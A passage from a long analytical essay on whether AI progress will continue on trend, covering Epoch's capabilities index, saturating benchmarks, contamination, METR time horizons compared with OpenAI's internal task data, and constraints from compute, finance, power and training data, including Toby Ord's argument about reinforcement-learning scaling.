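The size of a point on the index is arbitrary. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the frontier gained 0.55 units a year, which would be about 13 points on today's scale. The scale also has no true zero, so although GPT-5's score of 150 is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, that does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

A ten-point gain on Epoch AI's index corresponds to different gains on different benchmarks. According to Epoch, going from 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch also notes that when it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so ten points meant tasks about four times as long. If that relation still held, a steady 14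 points a year would multiply the time horizon by seven every year.

None of these figures measures usefulness. A model may gain 47 percentage points on visual puzzles without saving an office worker any time, while a small gain in reliability could let a company hand over a whole job to a model.

Naam asks in a section heading, "Is ECI exponential?" It is not exponential when measured in points, because the frontier gains about the same number each year. But under Epoch's formula, a steady gain in points makes the odds of success on any one benchmark grow exponentially. At ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, every 3.3 points doubles those odds. The straight line is also a result of the scale Epoch chose. If Epoch published 2^(ECI/5) instead of the ECI, every model would keep its rank and a rewritten formula would predict the same scores, but the chart would curve steeply upwards.

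Epoch AI nevertheless argues that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress. The claim about slopes is safer, at least for sudden changes. If progress abruptly doubles in speed, the line will kink on any smooth version of the scale. A gradual speed-up is harder to establish, because stretching the upper part of the scale can turn a straight line into one that curves upward.

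### How fast models exhaust new tests

People who argue that AI progress will continue on trend often cite individual benchmarks that models have recently mastered, rather than the index. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the model must infer the hidden rule behind coloured grids from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, it must play small games that come without instructions.

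| Benchmark | Launched | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 10% | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026) |

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think achieved the later score on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra the other two. On FrontierMath Tier 4, most of the rise came within a few months. Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, but GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

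Results like these are strong evidence against the claim that models could not do such problems at all. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because how long a benchmark lasts also depends on its design. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, explains the trade-off in choosing how hard the questions should be. A test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models very well near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely keeps the test useful for longer but leaves few questions at any one level, so the results are noisier.

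Epoch estimates that ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult but have different slopes. A model needs about 13 extra points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, frontier models would make that gain in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML, so someone who watched only ARC-AGI would think progress much faster than someone who watched only WeirdML. Designers also tend to aim new tests just above the best current models, so even steady progress will quickly exhaust one benchmark after another.

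A model can also improve by completing tasks faster and at lower cost, and this may be the only progress a test can still measure once scores are near 100%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a modest rise from 65.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% with Astra, but in OpenAI's simulations Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

### Leaked questions and faulty answers

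A model's training text may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model that has memorised an answer gets credit for a skill it may not have. Faulty test items usually lead to underestimates of a model's skill, because correct work is marked wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI coding, had both problems. It contains 500 real software faults to repair, with automatic tests to check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%, so a score well above that could be a sign of memorisation.

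Such faults distort results most when scores are near the top of the scale. When the best models were solving a fifth of the problems, a few dozen bad tests hardly affected the trend. Once models could solve most of the valid problems, the bad tests and leaked answers largely determined which model ranked first.

FrontierMath also had faulty problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the launch score of 5% and Astra's 97.6% come from different sets of problems. But the corrections cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have scored only about 9% on the rest.

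Developers can also choose which results to publish, or train specifically for well-known tests. Epoch AI limits the first problem by running its own evaluations and collecting independent ones. It has not fully solved the second, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index overstates how close those models are to the frontier.

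### The software around the model

The largest gap between two scores for the same model comes from ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the day the model came out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long game. OpenAI gave the higher figure in its announcement.

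Both scores are genuine. The higher one is relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's tools, but the foundation treats the lower one as the like-for-like figure for a trend. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, so changing the harness raised Astra's score by more than the gap between the two models. Someone who compared 0.5% in March with 99.9% in September would mistake better software for a better model. But even on the standard harness, the best score rose from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in less than six months.

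Safety filters cause a similar difficulty. When Claude Fable 5's filter refused a request from an outside evaluator, the evaluator could either count the task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, fell back on the older model in roughly 8% of its tasks. Counting those tasks as failures could lower Fable 5's score by up to eight percentage points, even though its capabilities would be the same.

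The index averages out some of these errors, but it cannot make up for a shortage of hard tests. Most benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score on Anthropic's internal version of the index less certain, according to a set of notes called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI's figures show the same problem. The interval for o3, from April 2025, is 3.2 points wide, while the interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

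## Whether test results carry over to real work

A program can mark the answers to nearly all the tasks behind METR's horizons and Epoch's index. Many sceptics accept the results but doubt that they carry over to ordinary work, where instructions are vague, circumstances change and no script can check the outcome. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

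METR listed the main differences between its test tasks and real work in its 2025 paper, and Witkin uses that list to criticise METR in Transformer. A program scores every task, so few tasks call for value judgements. The AI does not have to cooperate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to ration a limited resource, a single mistake rarely ruins the work, and the surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a software engineer may have to oversee projects lasting months or years, while METR's longest tasks at the time took a day or two.

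In an early test of whether messiness slows progress, METR researchers roughly rated their tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones but improved at a similar rate on both. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, concludes that AI is still on track to handle messy tasks but will take longer to do so. None of the tasks was as messy as original research, though, so the finding covers only less messy work.

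### Tasks that need judgement

In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, but they did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do.

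In November METR tested models on two tasks closer to the judgement that AI research requires. The models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings can both be true, since a design can be competent without being one METR would use.

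So models are improving at this work too, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. An expert has to read each design, which keeps the number of results small, and experts may raise their standards as they see better work. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so a model's score depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

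### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

AI companies can also examine the work their employees give to agents. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from a broader classification, so some categories may overlap.

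| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

How easily work can be checked does not by itself explain this pattern. Agents did worst at the code that runs models for users, which engineers can test, and better at communication, which no program can easily judge. Task length may explain part of the difference, because answering a question usually takes less time than writing that sort of code. Agents may also find it difficult to work within a large existing system, even when tests are available.

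Success without help is a demanding standard, and agents can be valuable well below it. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The sample is small and the respondents build the product, but their answer is plausible. Even if an agent fails half the time, its user can check the work and run several agents at once.

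### How fast the success rates rose

OpenAI's figures also permit a rough estimate of time horizons on real work. METR's formula needs success rates at two task lengths. The middle of each group, on a scale where every step is a doubling, is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. A curve through the two rates for each month gives these results:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
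|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they completed 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months, whatever the shape of the curve.

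The exact rates are much less reliable. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months. At 11%, it would have taken almost seven months to double. The same changes would make the 80% horizon either double every four and a half months or fall. An 80% horizon of 15 minutes is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it, so it shows roughly how reliable agents are but almost nothing about how fast they are improving.

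This arithmetic also can't separate better models from a different choice of tasks. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. The mix of tasks could easily have changed, because by October each researcher was running 11 times as much agent work as in May. If researchers learn which jobs agents are good at and delegate more of those, the success rate will rise even if the model hasn't improved. The success rate will understate the improvement if they respond to a better model by giving it harder problems. Running successive models on one fixed sample of real tasks would remove this problem.

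### Naam's thirty-threefold gap

Naam compared the companies' data with the benchmark trend on 21 November. At an 80% success rate, he calculated, benchmarks implied a horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He had already set out his doubts about self-improving AI in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

Naam's ratio divides a model's benchmark horizon by the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time. For the benchmark horizons, he converted the capability scores of the models that matched the companies' data into METR horizons. He estimated the real-task lengths from OpenAI's report and the published documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Another of his charts shows a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's real-task length and 177 times Google's.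 Those lengths are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same company figures, the matched models had benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours.

Naam's estimate of the level is reasonable, since 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes in the table above. Outside forecasting circles, Hanania cites the chart to defend people who judge AI by market indicators instead of extrapolating capability trends.

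Lewis notes that the intervals on Epoch's index depend on modelling assumptions, so a formula that converts points into hours depends on them too. But the conversion would have to be badly wrong to remove the gap. The gap is a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, or 25 points on the index at Epoch's original rate of five points per doubling.

METR's measurements allow a rough check without the index. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour if its success rate fell with task length as Opus 4.5's did. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the frontier would have reached about four hours by September. That is roughly 21 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, a smaller gap than the index gives but still very large.

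Differences in the human times could explain more of the gap. METR acknowledges that its testers are probably slower than insiders would be. In a small comparison in the 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates assume that one of its own researchers is doing the work, the same job could count as two hours at OpenAI and ten or more at METR. A factor of five would cut the gap from 33 to under 7, and a factor of 18 to under 2.

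Real records also contain tasks that nobody could complete. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. METR tries to include only tasks that a person can do. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible as set, agents would have completed about 58% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 44% of the longer ones. Their 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16, which would reduce the gap by a factor of 2.7. To find the true share, OpenAI would have to give its staff a sample of the same requests and count how many they could complete.

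Together, these two adjustments could account for most of the difference, which would make METR's and OpenAI's measurements compatible. But Naam is right that someone who reads "six hours" on a chart and expects an agent to do six hours of an experienced employee's work will be disappointed.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't rule this out because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, and Naam urges the company to publish data like OpenAI's. But the ratio of 33 compares a benchmark estimate with real work for matched models, so another company's lead cannot reduce it. Even if the comparison were across the whole frontier, Anthropic would have to be about 20 months ahead to explain a factor of 33, assuming one doubling every four months. Google's and OpenAI's figures are also close to each other.

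For a forecast, the growth of the real-work horizon matters much more than its present level. The horizon would reach the current benchmark level in about 20 months if it doubled every four months, in just over two years if it doubled every five, and in nearly eight years if it doubled every 19. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. His evidence is weak because, as noted above, a change of two percentage points in one success rate can make the 80% trend fast or negative. At the success rates OpenAI observed, progress on its own tasks looks only a little slower than on METR's. The new data are therefore consistent with Todd's point about messy tasks, though they cover only seven months and the selection of tasks may have made progress look faster than it was.

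### From finished tasks to finished products

A company earns nothing from a task until the work around it is done as well. Dominic Coey's *On Jaggedness* uses the O-ring model from economics, in which a product needs every step to succeed, so a single weak step limits the value of all the others. Suppose an experiment requires an agent to build an environment, launch a training run and monitor it. At OpenAI's success rates of 29%, 35% and 79% for these steps, the agent would complete all three only 8% of the time if the outcomes were independent. If a person does the first two steps, the agent succeeds 79% of the time, but the person's speed limits how many experiments get done.

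Coey expects companies to respond by redesigning jobs. They have an incentive to break messy work into separate pieces and build new sequences from steps that AI does well. An agent's success rate in today's jobs may therefore understate its eventual usefulness, much as lorries were less useful before there were roads for them.

A team can run more experiments without learning more from them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The rise coincided with both more compute and heavier use of agents. Tasks that are hard to automate could also hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

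Workers report large gains. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the effect is this large, and its 2025 trial supports that doubt. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. This is evidence that self-reports can be unreliable, but the trial used models from early 2025, so it doesn't show how current tools affect productivity.

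Repeating the experiment has become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers held some tasks back from the experiment because they expected AI to speed them up, so the comparison leaves out the tasks where AI helps most. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, so the hours spent on any one task no longer measure productivity.

### Capability and diffusion

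In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why more capable models may take a long time to change the economy. They distinguish between advances in what AI can do, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Organisations have to change their procedures, train people, assign responsibility for mistakes and satisfy regulators, and none of that speeds up when a new model comes out. Factories gained little from electricity at first, because owners just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

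Part of the delay comes from a lack of trust. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of METR's chart, the newsletter *Faster, Please!* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade large companies to hand work over (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). Their caution is reasonable, because a business liable for errors needs to know how often an agent fails and how much damage those failures do, and a 50% horizon gives neither.

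However, any disappointing results in ordinary companies may reflect limits in the models as well as slow adoption. OpenAI's researchers have the newest models, know how to use them and can adopt them without permission. In October, the typical researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Their agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

The diffusion argument is compatible with the trend claim. Models could keep improving at the recent rate while profits and employment hardly changed for years. Flat profits would therefore be poor evidence that capabilities had stalled, and large profits may still be far off even when test scores are rising. The diffusion argument is weakest where an AI company uses its own models for research, because the company can put a new capability to use within days.

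## Compute, algorithms, data and money as causes of the trend

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend has better grounds for extending it. In the causal version of the argument, AI models have improved because developers kept adding compute and training data, improving their algorithms and raising the money to pay for it all. Companies have already ordered or begun to build much of the input for the next year or two, so capability should keep rising for at least that long.

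The orders are large. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a single expansion by Anthropic. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of it to buy Google's AI chips, which arrive in about 16 stages, and expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Orders can also be delayed. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion in October 2026 because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

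Even if every chip arrives on time, it is uncertain whether more input still produces more capability and whether supply can keep growing once companies have filled today's orders.

### What a scaling law predicts

In its simplest form, a scaling law for a language model is

L = E + k × C^(−α)

L is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text. It is higher when the model gave a low probability to the fragment that came next. C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. The rest, k × C^(−α), is the error that more compute reduces. Researchers find the constant k and the exponent α by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their errors.

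In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. Their formula had no separate term for irreducible error, E. Hoffmann and colleagues included one two years later, and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible error. With either exponent, each further cut of the same proportion requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

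An 11% cut in L can reflect useful new skills, because L is the model's average error over a great deal of easy text. Suppose that average is 2.0, and 1% of the fragments are hard ones, such as the result of a calculation, on which the model's error is 5. If it learns to calculate and its error on those fragments falls to 1, the average falls by only 0.04, or 2%.

Small gains in reliability also let a model complete longer tasks. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong and can't recover from a mistake has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If it gets 0.5% wrong, it has an even chance of completing 138.

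Scaling laws predict how much a model's error will fall, but not which skills will appear. The link between lower error and new skills is only a pattern observed in past models, so a sceptic can accept scaling laws and still doubt that the next fall in error will bring anything useful. These laws also cover only pretraining, whereas many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which has its own returns to compute.

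### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute the old one did, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

If physical compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If growth in physical compute then slows to 2-fold a year, effective compute still grows 6-fold.

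| Effective compute after | Physical compute grows 5-fold a year | Physical compute grows 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 225 times | 36 times |
| 3 years | 3,375 times | 216 times |

Capability seems to rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress in the slower case would still be two-thirds as fast as in the faster one. A time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every six. The slowdown would be worse if researchers had too few chips for their experiments and efficiency growth fell as well. If compute and efficiency each grew 2-fold, the doubling time would be nearly eight months, close to METR's average since 2019. Even a severe shortage of new chips would therefore slow the trend before stopping it.

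Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of 4 to 6, though the leading companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. The growth in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. In 2024 researchers at Epoch estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in predicting text halved every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.8-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. Measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for about a quarter of the growth in effective compute at the low end of that range and about half at the high end. The faster efficiency grows, the less a shortage of chips would matter, provided that researchers could keep finding improvements without more chips.

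Some estimates use prices instead, and these are higher. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. A company can also cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one, though only after someone has paid for the large one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on benchmarks had depended on more expensive models.

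Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the starting point. If the first model to reach some level was wasteful, as many people think Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were, the next model to reach it will seem to show a huge gain in efficiency. The gains from better algorithms also depend partly on compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats older designs by more as models get larger, so part of what researchers count as algorithmic progress would have helped little without the extra chips.

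### Who pays for the chips

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. According to Fitzgerald, they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

The four big technology companies investing in AI can no longer cover that investment from their own income. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $24.5 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but was $9.1 billion short a year later, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Amazon and Meta also spent more than they took in. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. When the four companies published their results in late October, their combined market value fell by about $900 billion in a day. Growth is also slowing in some of the businesses that pay for the investment. Alphabet's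 advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

The usual reply is that customers are buying. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing in the same week, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose less than fourfold, to $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

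Growth has slowed since. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 150% between the first and second quarters and by 45% between the second and third. If sustained, growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

The danger is that a company's spending commitments will outlast its growth. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The payments are spread over years, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time.

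Lenders have so far been willing to take that risk, though they charge more for debt without outside backing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion debt for those chips if Anthropic stops paying. The largest block of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, which is a reasonable reading of deals that lenders made when Anthropic was much smaller. But its analysis predates October's fall in share prices, and Broadcom also earns its money from AI, so a slump in demand would weaken Broadcom and Anthropic together.

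The trend is harder to forecast further ahead because of the sums involved. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America thinks the big data-centre owners could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about 60% above the four companies' plans for 2026. If chips keep getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, that money would buy roughly twice as much new computing power as in 2026. Even this high estimate implies much less than the 4- or 5-fold growth behind recent models.

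### Why leading companies can outgrow the chip supply

Leading AI companies have a way round this for a while, because most of the world's AI chips belong to somebody else or do other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. A company can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share, as recent growth rates show:

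| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Electric power of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold |

The spending and chip-sales figures come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will reach 40% in about two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that continued 4-fold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even with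 flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing and improving as new chips were added, so there is no reason to expect progress to stop at that point.

Chip sales grew about 6-fold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Memory is becoming a larger obstacle to growth. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, made up 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 and 63% two years later, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

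The industry can also get more out of the chips it has. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Demand seems to have risen faster still. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment did not buy enough compute to meet demand. This should reassure anyone worried about an investment bubble, but researchers can't use chips for training while those chips are serving paying customers.

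### Electric power

At full capacity, OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The company expects to need more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Arranging a new connection to the grid can take years.

Cost is less of an obstacle to powering data centres than time. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. An owner who has spent that much will pay several times the usual price for electricity rather than leave the chips idle. Developers can install gas turbines on site, add solar panels and batteries, or spread a training run over several data centres. For these reasons Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, judged that power was unlikely to be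 a bottleneck before 2028 and that any bottleneck after that could probably be solved.

The record so far fits that judgement. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing power has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with each watt. But suitable sites are scarce. Anthropic relies for its expansion on five separate projects whose developers already had land, permits and power connections, and few such sites will be left for companies that come later.

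### Running out of human text

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer should increase a model's size and its training text in about the same proportion. Compute is roughly the product of the two, so the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If compute rises 5-fold in a year, text should rise about 2.2-fold.

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 2024, and Epoch AI's researchers estimated that year that the usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens. If training datasets grew 2.2-fold a year, developers would use all of it in under four years. This estimate is rough because developers can train on the same text several times and the quality of the text varies, but it agrees with Epoch AI's view that human text would last until at least 2027.

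Developers already have two substitutes for human-written text: text generated by models, and reinforcement learning, which needs problems and a way to check answers but no human solutions. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go than any person by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Computers can also check answers in mathematics and programming. Where answers can't be checked easily, generated text may just repeat the model's existing mistakes. The shortage of data is therefore much less of a limit in mathematics and programming, where models could keep improving quickly even if they ran short of useful material for work that needs judgement.

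Reinforcement learning also uses compute much less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns something from every fragment it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of fragments and learn only whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that it yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. Developers who use reinforcement learning to get around the shortage of text therefore need more chips.

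### Toby Ord's case that the cheap gains are over

Ord published the best-developed argument for a slowdown in October 2025. He accepted that reasoning models had improved impressively and asked how much compute the gains had required. His main evidence was a pair of graphs that OpenAI had released with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot o1's score on a hard mathematics competition for school students against compute.

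o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much compute per question, but only from about 33% to 66% when it was trained with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later graph for o3 showed a similar return, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

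Reinforcement learning was nevertheless a bargain, because developers began with so little of it. Ord's argument turns on how the bill grows as they add more. Taking the pretraining compute as 1, the sums are:

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Factor by which a further tenfold increase multiplies the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
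| 10 | 11 | 9.2 |

Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves the model as much as letting it think for three times as long. The early increases add almost nothing to the training budget, but the later ones multiply it. Ord thought that xAI had already reached the third row with Grok 4 and that its rivals were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from scaling reinforcement learning. By his rough estimate, reinforcement learning alone would need a millionfold increase in compute to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4.

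That would leave longer thinking as the main way to turn compute into better results, which costs money every time somebody uses the model. Ord had already argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining had stalled. If he is right about all three sources of improvement, much of the progress since late 2024 was a one-off.

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts part of this argument but disputes the numbers. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the axes of the o1 graphs, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Those slopes can also change. In one published comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. If developers doubled the slope on o1's graph, 100 times the compute would achieve what Ord thought would take 10,000 times.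 Developers had little reason to look for such improvements while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget.

Since October 2025, Epoch's index has kept rising at about its earlier rate, and METR's latest figures show no slowdown either. But companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning they do, so outsiders can't tell whether they found better methods or just spent more. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year at the time. Ord seems to have been too pessimistic about how soon progress would slow, but he may still be right that it now depends on rapidly rising budgets.

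### The cost of longer thinking

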